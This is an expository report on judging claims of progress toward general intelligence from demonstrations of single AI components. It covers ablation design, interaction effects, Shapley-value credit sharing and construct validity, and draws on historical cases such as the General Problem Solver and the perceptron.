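# Judging claims of progress toward general intelligence from demonstrations of single components

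## What is claimed when one part of a system is shown to work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with the broad intellectual competence of a human being, rather than one that can only play chess or transcribe speech. Researchers and companies working towards it usually demonstrate a single component, such as an attention mechanism, a memory store or a planning module. They report that the component works, and then say what this means for general intelligence. The second claim needs different evidence from the first.

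*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a typical case. It describes a small neural network, with 27 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), built around two modules, one that updates slowly and one that updates fast. The network solved 40.3% of the tasks in ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a far larger model, solved 34.5%. The paper concludes that the network has potential as "a transformative advancement toward universal computation and general-purpose reasoning systems".

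### Components, architectures and abilities

A component is a module, mechanism or procedure in an AI system that an engineer could remove or replace while keeping the rest. The slow module in Wang and colleagues' network is a component, and so is the procedure that determines when the network stops computing. A system's architecture is the fixed arrangement of its components and the way they pass information to each other. An ability is something the system can do, such as retaining new facts, whichever component produces it.

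The literature does not distinguish between these words. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis by ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, lists exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution as the four "components" of agentic intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) likewise refers to ten "core cognitive components", including reasoning and memory. By the definitions above, all of these are abilities, since exploration, for example, cannot be removed from a model and replaced with a different version.

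Memory shows how misleading it can be to confuse a mechanism with an ability. A language model's context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, holds information for as long as a conversation lasts. Hendrycks and colleagues attributed part of GPT-4's trouble with long documents to its small window. They found that GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, no longer had this trouble, and gave it full marks for reading comprehension. Although the mechanism had improved a great deal, both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which the researchers define as the ability to stably acquire, consolidate and store new information from recent experiences. One of their sample requests for this ability is "Please summarize the ending of my novel draft from yesterday."

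Hendrycks and colleagues call the use of long context windows in place of real storage a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another. This approach is inefficient and breaks down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. The component that does supply the ability to remember may not look like a memory. They suggest a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a trained model, which would keep adjusting to new experiences. Showing that a memory module works is therefore separate from showing that the system remembers, which requires a test with a delay.

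### Two definitions of general intelligence

Few people agree on what AGI is, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* shows. Two of the proposed definitions are precise enough to imply tests, and the tests are very different.

ARC Prize would call a system an AGI if it could learn every skill that people can learn, as efficiently as they do. Its ARC-AGI-3 test therefore measures learning by putting the system into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, where it has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The score depends on how many actions this takes. About 500 members of the public played the games first, and the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

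Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of the adult's abilities. They measure this with a long series of tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten broad abilities, from general knowledge to auditory processing, and a total score of 100% signifies AGI.

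The same component can earn very different credit under Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-part battery and under ARC-AGI-3. A good speech recogniser is worth up to four points out of a hundred in the battery but is no help in ARC-AGI-3's abstract turn-based games. A component that lets a system carry what it learned on one level over to the next could save actions throughout ARC-AGI-3, but it would leave most of the battery's points, such as those for knowledge, mathematics and hearing, unchanged. A claim of "progress toward general intelligence" is therefore incomplete until its author says which definition it uses.

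### Four claims

A demonstration of one component may support any of four claims. This division and its order are a working tool for this report, not an established scheme from the literature. The right-hand column applies them to Wang and colleagues' network.

| Claim | What it asserts | In the opening case |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | The system with the component really achieves the reported result | The network does solve 40.3% of the ARC-AGI tasks |
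| Attribution | The component, and not something else in the system or its training, causes the result | The two-speed hierarchy is what produces the score |
| Transfer | The component keeps its benefit on other tasks, at larger scale or inside other systems | The hierarchy would also help a large language model |
| Relevance | The component removes an obstacle to general intelligence | Shallow computation holds today's models back, and the hierarchy cures it |

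One claim can hold while the next fails. Suppose a delivery firm fits an electric van with new brakes that recover energy, and the van's range rises from 200 to 240 kilometres. The fleet manager repeats the drive and gets 240 again, so the effect claim holds. But the mechanics also changed the tyres that week. When they put the old brakes back and leave the new tyres on, the van still covers 236 kilometres. The attribution claim therefore fails, because most of the gain remains without the new brakes.

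Suppose instead that the range drops back to 200. The gain can then be attributed to the brakes, but it may not transfer to other routes. The test route ran through a hilly town with a traffic light at every corner, and on the motorway, where drivers hardly brake, the system has almost no energy to recover. Or suppose that the gain does transfer, and the brakes help on every route and in every van the firm owns. They still don't help the firm retire its diesel lorries, which was its aim, because the lorries carry twenty-tonne loads that no van can take.

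Wang and colleagues report "more than a twofold performance improvement" over a plain transformer, the standard design for language models. They made two changes at once, adding a hierarchy and an adaptive stopping procedure, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

A researcher cannot safely collect evidence for each claim separately and add it up. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported inferences do not automatically make a well-supported chain. The conclusion of one study has to be the starting point of the next, and he proposes checking this on five counts: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In his example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application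 that looks up its own sources. Both figures can be true while a fifth of the finished memos are defective, because the application omits a decisive case on 20% of requests and neither study measured omissions.

A chain can break even where the two studies do meet. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D the state of its draft (defective or not) and Z the state of the memo after a lawyer's review. Then:

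P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B), summed over the possible draft states d

One study may supply P(D | B) and another P(Z | D), but the formula needs P(Z | D, B). P(Z | D) is a safe substitute only if, for a draft in a given state, the benchmark score gives no further information about the review. That may well be false. Reynolds imagines high-scoring systems that mostly fail by leaving a case out, which no citation reveals, and low-scoring ones that mostly fail by inventing a case, which any reviewer spots. An average catch rate would then overstate how often reviewers catch the errors of the highest-scoring systems.

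Reynolds is writing about the move from benchmarks to professional use, but his point also applies to components. Evidence that a memory module improves a small puzzle solver and evidence that a different version of the module helps a large language model may have little in common beyond the word "memory". Vendors of legal-research tools also inferred an ability from a component when they advertised them as free of hallucination (invented or false content) because the tools retrieve text from trusted databases. The tools did retrieve text this way, but a preregistered evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which Reynolds cites, found that the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

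### Necessary and sufficient components

A common defence of a modest component result is that the component is necessary for general intelligence, even if it is not sufficient. A component is necessary if no system can be generally intelligent without it, and sufficient if adding it to a system is enough to make that system generally intelligent. The usual experiment, in which researchers remove the component from one system and the score falls, establishes neither. It shows only that this system, as built, needs the component to get this result. A system with a different design might not need it, just as a belt-driven bicycle does not need a chain.

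General intelligence is more likely to require a particular ability than a particular component. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia. Even if they are right, a given memory module may not be necessary, since an adapter or something not yet invented might supply the same ability. The step from "memory is necessary" to "this memory module is necessary" is easy to miss when the ability and the module are both called memory. The engine comparison is also only an analogy and provides no experimental evidence that each ability is necessary. Every ability in their scheme is necessary by stipulation, because only a score of 100% counts as AGI.

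A single working component is usually insufficient for general intelligence because the system lacks more than one ability. In the 2025 assessment, GPT-5 scored zero on long-term storage, avoiding hallucinations, visual reasoning and adapting to rules that it had to infer from feedback. A perfect memory module would not obviously fix the other three. It might help, since Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the abilities depend heavily on one another, but testing the module alone cannot show how much.

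### Whether the test measures the ability

The effect claim need only be about the score, whereas the relevance claim is about an ability and uses the score only as evidence of it. For the relevance claim to hold, the test must measure what its name says it measures, which psychologists call construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon that the benchmark targets.

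A test can mismeasure an ability in two ways, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance. Underrepresentation means that the test covers only part of the ability, as when a memory test only involves recalling a phone number after one minute. Irrelevant variance means that something other than the ability affects the score, as when models that remember the answers to a memory test lose points for not following a rigid format.

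Both concerns apply to AI benchmarks. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% had any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, which they judge generally valid for school mathematics. The problem arises when people treat a GSM8K score as a measure of logical reasoning.

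More recent evidence suggests that even the labels on the tests are unreliable. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks, on the reasoning that two benchmarks should rank the models more similarly if they measure the same thing than if they measure different things. Benchmarks for "reasoning" and benchmarks for "knowledge" agreed with each other about as well as benchmarks within either group. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, tracked the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked the other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong through prejudice or simply through poor reasoning.

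These correlations do not prove that reasoning and knowledge are one ability. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that a single dimension of general model quality may drive performance across many benchmarks, and they did not remove it from the analysis. Still, a component that raises a "reasoning" score may have improved something else. The evidence would be more persuasive if the component raised scores on several differently built tests of the same ability and left scores on tests of other abilities roughly unchanged.

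Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that a machine that scores well on a test designed for people will not necessarily be able to do what a person with a similar score could do. Hendrycks and colleagues, who borrow from human test batteries, partly address this objection. They define tasks instead of fixed question sets, recommend rephrasing questions to guard against memorised answers, and usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for success on the task it is meant to test.

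The difficulty in the opening case begins with the test's name, ARC-AGI. Wang and colleagues describe it as a key benchmark for measuring artificial general intelligence, while Hendrycks and colleagues classify it as a test of on-the-spot reasoning, one of ten abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 under one of two test set-ups. ARC Prize, which runs the test, still declined to call the model AGI because the games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the real world.

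## Experiments and standards for crediting a result to a component

Good experiments on separate mechanisms may never add up to an understanding of the whole system. Allen Newell, who worked in both psychology and AI, made this complaint about experimental psychology in *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973). He thought the symposium papers he was commenting on were excellent, but he worried about the strategy behind them. Psychologists treated research as a game of twenty questions, putting one either-or question to nature after another. Newell listed 24 such questions, including whether the mind works serially or in parallel, and 59 phenomena that psychologists had studied. He could not see how another forty questions and another hundred phenomena would amount to a science of the mind, since psychologists never seemed to settle the questions they already had.

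One of Newell's examples concerns people who hear two series of items at once, one in each ear. They find it easier to report everything from one ear and then everything from the other than to report the items in pairs. In the 1950s, Donald Broadbent attributed this to the time it takes to switch between ears. Hundreds of papers later, in 1972, Wingfield and Byrnes proposed instead that items fade the longer they stay in short-term memory. Newell did not judge whether they were right, but he was confident that their article would not settle the issue.

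Newell thought psychologists' results were hard to combine partly because people can do the same task by different methods. An experiment that isolates one or two mechanisms leaves the rest of the method open, including what he called the control structure, which determines the next operation. A psychologist who dislikes a result can then always propose another method that would explain it. Averaging over methods makes the problem worse. If every learner jumps from failure to success in a single trial, but each at a different trial, the average curve rises smoothly and seems to show gradual learning, even though nobody learned gradually. Newell also thought psychologists carried too little from one experiment to the next, usually just the answer to an either-or question, so nobody could tell whether the results were compatible.

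His remedies all require separate findings to fit together. Psychologists could build complete models that perform the experimental task, write a single program that performs many tasks, or direct a series of studies at one complex task. Donald Dansereau's thesis, on how people multiply numbers such as 17 and 638 in their heads, was a partial example of the last approach. His model had half a dozen or more parameters, such as the time it takes to move a number in and out of memory. He measured each in a separate small experiment, then used them all to predict performance on the whole task, so an error in one could throw off the overall prediction.

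Newell exempted AI from his complaint about psychology because he thought AI had "the ingredients of accumulation": new programs kept appearing that did everything their predecessors did and more. His argument therefore applies to AI components only by analogy. The analogy is good when researchers report on one module and leave the rest of the system unexamined, but weaker when they can remove the module and rerun the system, which psychologists cannot do with a person.

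### Standards for whole systems

Langley and Messina (2004), in *Experimental Studies of Integrated Cognitive Systems*, ask what an experimenter can vary and measure when studying an integrated system. The experimenter can vary features of the tasks and characteristics of the system, including its knowledge and experience. The goal is to understand how behaviour depends on both, which a single score on one task cannot show.

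In *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, Laird, Wray and colleagues list components among the things to vary in experiments, by adding, removing or modifying them. They summarise an October 2008 workshop that did not recommend particular tests, but they insist that researchers state their claim first, because different claims need different experiments. A demonstration can support the claim that a system can do something, such as plan, for the kinds of task that the researchers tried. It shows that the design is sufficient, but not whether other designs would do as well. The most common claim is that a change has improved a system, and testing it requires comparing the system before and after the change across a range of tasks. To claim that one system outperforms another, researchers have to run two complete systems on similar tasks, and to claim that a system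 behaves like a person, they need human data.

Complete systems are the hardest to compare fairly. A US Air Force programme called AMBR compared four architectures on a few tasks from one domain. According to Laird and colleagues, one lesson was that it is important, and difficult, to control for the knowledge designers build into each system. A system's good behaviour may come more from clever engineering of that knowledge than from its architecture. Training data plays much the same role in a language model.

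A component can also pass every test of its own and still be useless to the whole system. Newell complained that theorists of short-term memory had not shown how a person with the limited memory they described could function intelligently. Such a theory might predict exactly which items on a list people forget, yet imply that nobody can follow a story. Anderson and Lebiere's Newell Test (2003) is meant to catch such failures by judging a theory of the mind against twelve criteria taken from Newell's writings. Laird and colleagues mention it as a possible framework for evaluation. Nine of the criteria concern what a mind must achieve: flexible behaviour, operation in real time, effective adaptation, use of vast knowledge, robustness to the unexpected, combination of different kinds of knowledge, language, self-awareness and learning. The other three require that such a mind could develop as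 a child's does, could have evolved and could run on a brain.

Anderson and Lebiere applied the Newell Test to ACT-R, their own theory, and to classical connectionism, which explains thought by simple neural networks. They first gave ACT-R letter grades. When reviewers persuaded them to include a rival, they thought it improper to grade their own theory against it, so they ranked each theory's results from its best criterion to its worst. ACT-R's best result was on real-time operation and connectionism's was on its fit with the brain, while both did worst on evolution. The ranking shows a theory's supporters where to work next. It cannot measure overall progress, because every theory gets one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". If a new component improved ACT-R's language enough to raise its rank, another criterion would have to drop, even if ACT-R did as well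 on that criterion as before. The test is therefore more useful to AI researchers as a checklist than as a score, and they can ignore the criteria about childhood, evolution and the brain unless they claim to be modelling people.

### How an ablation works

The standard experiment on a single component is an ablation, in which researchers remove or replace the component, keep the rest of the system fixed and measure the change. For example, a puzzle solver might consist of a base system and two additions: a memory that keeps notes, and a refinement procedure that lets the solver revise its answer several times. If the solver scores 60 out of 100 with both additions, researchers could ablate the memory by removing it, keeping the base system and the refinement procedure fixed, and comparing the new score with 60.

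1. The researchers write down which component they are testing and which score they expect to fall.
2. They build a second version of the solver with no memory, or with something simpler in its place.
3. They train both versions on the same data, with the same amount of computation and the same effort spent on tuning.
4. They run both versions several times on the same test puzzles.
5. They subtract one average score from the other, and compare the difference with the scatter between runs.

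*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes two basic ablation designs. In a leave-one-out ablation, researchers remove one component at a time from the full system. In an add-one-in ablation, they add components to the baseline one after another and record the gain at each step.

An ablation can change a component instead of removing it. The instructions in *AblationBench* (2025), a test of how well AI agents plan ablations for research papers, include this point. Replacing a module often gives a fairer comparison than deleting it, because deletion also makes the neural network smaller. To find out whether a special design matters, researchers can substitute an ordinary module of similar size, as ARC Prize did when it swapped the core of Wang and colleagues' network for a transformer.

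Researchers can also switch off part of a trained network while it runs, without retraining it. This answers a narrower question, which *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) phrases as "Is this component necessary for the observed behavior?" A component may be necessary only because this network learned to rely on it during training.

How researchers switch off a component also affects the result. The simplest method is to set its output to zero, but *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of methods for looking inside neural networks, warns that zeros can cause disruptions that never occur in normal use. If a component always sends the next layer a value between 4 and 6, a zero may disrupt that layer and lower the score even if the component carried no useful information. Researchers can avoid this by substituting the component's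 average output, here about 5, or an output it produced for a different input.

### Ways an ablation can mislead

A component may look good because its competitor had too little tuning. Developers choose some of a neural network's settings, such as how fast it learns, by trial and error, and they tend to try harder with their own invention than with the baseline. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tuned several designs with the same automatic procedure. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, then outperformed more recent ones that had seemed to surpass it. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, criticised the field's habit of failing to identify the sources of empirical gains. They wrote that some papers emphasised unnecessary changes to a network's design when the gains came from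 tuning.

Unequal computation has a similar effect. The refinement procedure in the invented solver raises the base score from 20 to 40, but if it revises each answer seven times, the solver uses about eight times as much computation. In a matched baseline, a simpler system with the same data, computation and tuning effort, the base solver would make eight independent attempts and submit its most frequent answer. If this scored 33, 13 of the 20 points gained would come from extra computation and 7 from refinement.

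Chance can also produce a gain. Training the same network twice gives different scores, because training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Suppose the scores of each version of the solver vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between one run of each of two versions then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7 points. If adding the memory to the base solver raises the average score from 20 to 22, a single pair of runs could easily show a gain of 8 or a loss of 4. Averaging 32 runs of each version would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 1 point.

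*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* lists running ablations with one seed under one set of conditions as a common failure. A component that helps on average may do harm under rare conditions, which such an experiment doesn't test. Newell's warning about averages is similar, since a memory that helps a solver with long puzzles but hinders it on short ones may show no effect overall. The guide also recommends correcting for the number of components tested when there are many. If ten components are all useless and each has a 5% chance of looking useful by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

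A component that matters can appear worthless if another component can do the same job. Suppose an assistant can find its user's earlier instructions in both its memory module and its context window. It can read them in the window if the module is removed, or retrieve them from the module if the window is too short. Neither ablation lowers performance, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither component matters. The researcher has to remove both to see that the assistant needs at least one of them. Retraining the system after removing a component can also hide that component's role, because the rest of the network may learn to do its job.

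### Components that depend on each other

Removing components one at a time is misleading whenever the value of one depends on another, as the full set of scores for the invented solver shows.

| | Without refinement | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 20 | 40 |
| With memory | 22 | 60 |

Removing the memory from the full system lowers its score by 20 points, but adding it to the base system raises the score by only 2. Both figures are correct, and a team could honestly publish either. They might differ because, for example, the memory stores half-finished answers, which are of little use to the base system if its solver never revises anything.

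The interaction is the amount by which the joint effect of two components differs from the sum of their separate effects. The memory and refinement together add 60 − 20 = 40 points. Separately, the memory adds 2 and refinement adds 20, so the interaction is 40 − 22 = 18 points. If the parts of a mind achieve much more together than separately, as the cognitive synergy hypothesis holds, we would expect a positive interaction. To measure it, researchers need a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the components. They also need more runs than for a simple comparison, because noise in all four scores affects the result. With the scatter assumed above, an interaction calculated from single runs has a standard deviation of 8 points.

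Neither of the usual ablation designs divides the 40 points satisfactorily. Leave-one-out credits the memory with 20 points and refinement with 38, which adds up to 58 instead of 40. Add-one-in credits always add up to 40, but each component's share depends on the order in which they are added. The memory gets 2 points and refinement gets 38 if the memory is added first, but each gets 20 if refinement is added first.

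The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging over every possible order. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, devised it for sharing out the winnings of a coalition. Let v(S) be the score of a system that contains the set S of components, let |S| be the number of components in S, and let k be the number of components in the full system. The Shapley value of component i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over every set S that does not contain i

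The second bracket is the gain from adding component i to a system that already has the components in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those components come before i. With two components there are only two orders, so the calculation is short:

- Memory: (2 + 20) / 2 = 11 points
- Refinement: (20 + 38) / 2 = 29 points

The shares now add up to 40. Each consists of the component's separate effect plus half of the interaction, 9 points.

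The Shapley value differs most from removal tests when every component is indispensable. Suppose a system of k components gains nothing over its baseline unless all of them are present. Removing any one loses the whole gain, so a removal test credits each component with 100%, and the credit for five components adds up to 500%. The Shapley value gives each component 1/k, or 20% if there are five, because the gain appears only when the last component is added, and each is last in 1/k of the possible orders. Removal tests err in the opposite direction when any one component would be enough. Removing one then loses none of the gain, so each gets 0%. The Shapley value still gives each 1/k, because the gain appears when the first component is added, and each is first equally often.

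*Unboxing the Black Box* describes research that rates single neurons by estimated Shapley values, because two neurons may both be required for an improvement. The values are estimated because exact ones soon take too much computation as the number of components grows. A system with ten components has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions, and five seeds for each would mean 5,120 training runs. Leave-one-out needs only 11 versions. A practical compromise is to test every combination of the two or three components most likely to depend on each other, and to estimate the rest from a random sample of the orders in which components can be added.

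A Shapley value is a rule for sharing credit, not a property of the component. It depends, for example, on how finely the researchers divide the system. If a system has two indispensable components, one of them a memory, each gets half of the credit. If the researchers instead count the memory as two components, a store and a procedure for searching it, each of the three indispensable parts gets a third, and the memory's total share rises to two thirds even though the machine is the same.

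The size of an interaction between components depends on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. If adding a memory component raises a base system's score from 20 to 30 and a refined system's score from 40 to 60, the gains are 10 and 20 points, so the interaction is 10 points. But the memory multiplies both scores by 1.5, so there is no interaction in ratios. Researchers who report that a component "doubled the score" should therefore give all the scores, not just the ratio.

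### Controls for each claim

These experiments mostly test the attribution claim. The other three claims need controls of their own.

| Claim | Controls | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Several seeds; a repetition by outsiders; a held-out set, meaning test tasks that the developers have never had | The score drops on the held-out set |
| Attribution | A matched baseline; replacement as well as removal; a factorial test of components that may interact | The matched baseline scores about as well |
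| Transfer | The same ablation on other tasks, at larger scale and inside other systems | The gain from the component shrinks or reverses |
| Relevance | A stated definition of general intelligence; several differently built tests of the ability; a test of whether its lack really limits the system | The system fails just as often once it has the ability |

To show that a component's benefit transfers, researchers have to repeat the ablation in the new setting. A high score on a new task shows that the system transfers, but the component may contribute nothing there. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* notes that even a clean ablation does not show that the component would help on a different benchmark. A change of scale can matter as much as a change of task. In the invented solver, the memory adds 20 points only because refinement is present. A larger model that gets its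 answers right the first time might have nothing to refine, and so little use for the memory.

The relevance claim is the only one that researchers can partly test before they build the component. Suppose an assistant forgets its user's project overnight and rarely finishes tasks that take more than a day. A developer could write perfect notes by hand each evening and give them to the assistant in the morning. If it still doesn't finish these tasks because it plans badly, a memory module that only supplied such notes would not have solved the problem. If it does finish them, forgetting was an obstacle for that assistant, and the developer still has to build a module that can write the notes.

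## The General Problem Solver, the perceptron and the first-step fallacy

In the late 1950s, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program they named the General Problem Solver, or GPS. They wanted to understand how people solve problems, learn, adapt and create. The central component of GPS was a procedure called means-ends analysis, and the word "general" was a claim about how widely that procedure would apply.

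The word "general" was already in the title of Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), where it had a fairly precise meaning. GPS kept its problem-solving methods separate from its information about any one subject, so the same methods could in principle work on logic, algebra or a puzzle with pegs and discs. The team also proposed GPS as a theory of human thought, and compared its steps with transcripts of students who talked aloud as they worked on the same logic problems.

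### Means-ends analysis on a small problem

In means-ends analysis, the program compares the current state with the goal, picks a difference between them, looks up an operation that reduces differences of that kind, and applies it. If the operation can't be applied yet, the program sets a new goal of changing the state so that it can be.

Take the statement "The shop is open, and if Ann doesn't pay by card, she pays in cash." The task is to turn it into "Ann pays in cash or by card, and the shop is open", using only fixed rules of logic. With R for the shop being open, P for card and Q for cash, GPS has to get from "R and (if not P, then Q)" to "(Q or P) and R". An online summary, *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, reproduces a trace in which GPS does this in 16 goals. They come down to four steps:

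1. GPS compares the two expressions and finds R on the left in one and on the right in the other. It has a rule for swapping sides, and gets "(if not P, then Q) and R".
2. The right-hand sides now match, but on the left GPS has an "if … then" where it needs an "or". It tries a rule that converts between "and" and "or". The expression contains neither inside the brackets, so GPS would first have to get rid of the "if … then". That is no easier than the problem it started with, and GPS drops the idea.
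3. It tries another rule, which turns "if A, then B" into "not A, or B". Here A is "not P". The two negations cancel, which gives "(P or Q) and R".
4. Only the order of P and Q is still wrong. GPS swaps them, finds the two expressions identical and stops.

In step 2, GPS goes beyond trial and error by abandoning a subgoal that would lead it in circles. But people had already supplied the rules, the list of differences worth noticing, a table linking each difference to the rules that reduce it, and a ranking of the differences by difficulty.

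A problem this short is also a poor test of means-ends analysis. GPS had 12 rules for logic, and the solution applies three in a row. If each rule could apply in only one place, there would be 12³ = 1,728 sequences of three, and a computer could try them all without means-ends analysis. For ten steps, there would be about 62 billion sequences. Researchers would need problems long enough for blind search to fail before they could credit means-ends analysis with a success.

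### Eleven tasks for one program

The General Problem Solver's transfer claim was seriously tested, unlike those of most components. Ernst and Newell's *GPS* (1969), a book that grew out of a 1966 thesis, reports the results of giving the program eleven kinds of task, including symbolic integration, the Tower of Hanoi (the puzzle with pegs and discs), the missionaries and cannibals river crossing, and sentence parsing. One program with one central method could work on all of them.

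Before GPS could attempt a task, someone had to describe the situations, the permitted operations and the relevant differences in a form it could use, and the choice of description could make the problem easy or hopeless. The title of Ernst and Newell's *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967) refers to this difficulty. A form general enough to describe many tasks gives the methods less to work with. GPS also solved only small problems, and programs written for a single subject did better on that subject.

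So the effect claim held, and the transfer claim held for tasks that people had already put into the right form. GPS fell short on the relevance claim, because much of what makes an unfamiliar problem hard is working out what the situation is, which moves are possible and which differences matter, and people did that part before GPS started.

According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell turned increasingly to the limitations and inflexibilities that stopped these early models from growing into a wholly general theory of the mind, and he worked on them for thirty years. In 1971 Simon and Newell described their strategy as writing programs for many tasks and then extracting the components of general intelligence from them. This makes sense only if the components that the programs share are the ones that matter. GPS could not set up a new problem for itself,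 and if a person had set up every task, none of the other programs would have that ability either.

Their public predictions went much further than these results. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". She also quotes his and Newell's later hypothesis that a physical symbol system (something much like a digital computer) has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". GPS could at best show that such a system was sufficient for the problems it solved, and had no bearing on whether one was necessary.

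### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a machine that learned from examples, attracted even bolder claims. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration it reported, a computer learned after about fifty attempts to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

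A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and gives the output 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold. After a wrong answer, a learning rule adjusts the weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) proved that a machine with one trained layer of this kind can solve only a limited class of problems. The smallest example is a staircase lamp with two switches, which should be lit when exactly one switch is up. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ. The perceptron lights the lamp when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ, so it needs:

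- no light with both switches down: 0 ≤ θ
- light with only one switch up: w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ
- no light with both switches up: w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training cannot succeed.

A second layer solves the problem. One unit turns on when at least one switch is up, another turns on when both are, and a final unit lights the lamp when the first is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that layers could be stacked, but said their intuition was that the extension would be sterile. Nobody then had a good way to train the inner layers. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised in 1986, provided one by calculating how much each inner weight contributed to the error.

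Mitchell recounts that the networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on fairly simple examples but failed to scale up to complex problems. Around 2010, huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods finally made many-layered networks the basis of speech recognition, machine translation and image recognition. This is a strong interaction in the sense of the previous section. Weighted sums with adjustable weights were of little use in 1969 but very useful forty years later because the components and resources they depended on had become available.

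### What an early success is evidence of

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, called the optimism that follows an early success the "first-step fallacy". His best-known example of a difficulty that can come later is the sentence "The box was in the pen", said of a child's toy box. A translator has to know that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A program may translate thousands of simple sentences correctly, and its makers still won't know whether it will ever translate this one.

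The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term and, in a passage that Mitchell quotes, described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that even a trivial improvement brings them closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Calling something a first step assumes that the goal can be reached and that continuing with the same approach will reach it.

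Mitchell generalizes this and denies that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Her examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, "hailed as the first step of an AI revolution"; Watson, which IBM called a first step into a new era of computing; and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which one commentator called a step towards general intelligence. She writes that the obstacle hidden by the supposed continuum has always been common sense.

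The argument is a sound objection to certainty, but it doesn't show that early success is no evidence at all. Suppose one approach in twenty would eventually reach the goal, and all of those would pass a certain early demonstration. If 80% of the dead ends would pass it too, a success raises the chance that an approach will reach the goal from 5% to about 6%. If only 20% of the dead ends would pass, the chance rises to about 21%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how many hopeless methods would also have passed. The perceptron learned to tell left from right on its cards, and a great many hopeless methods could have done the same.

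Dreyfus drew a stronger conclusion: there is no reason to believe AI is getting closer or is even possible, so talk of incremental progress towards it makes no sense. Pointing out that obstacles may lie ahead is not enough to support this. The comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because everybody knows that trees end well short of the moon. Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons with one layer had a comparable limit, but they had no such proof for networks with several layers, which continued to improve.

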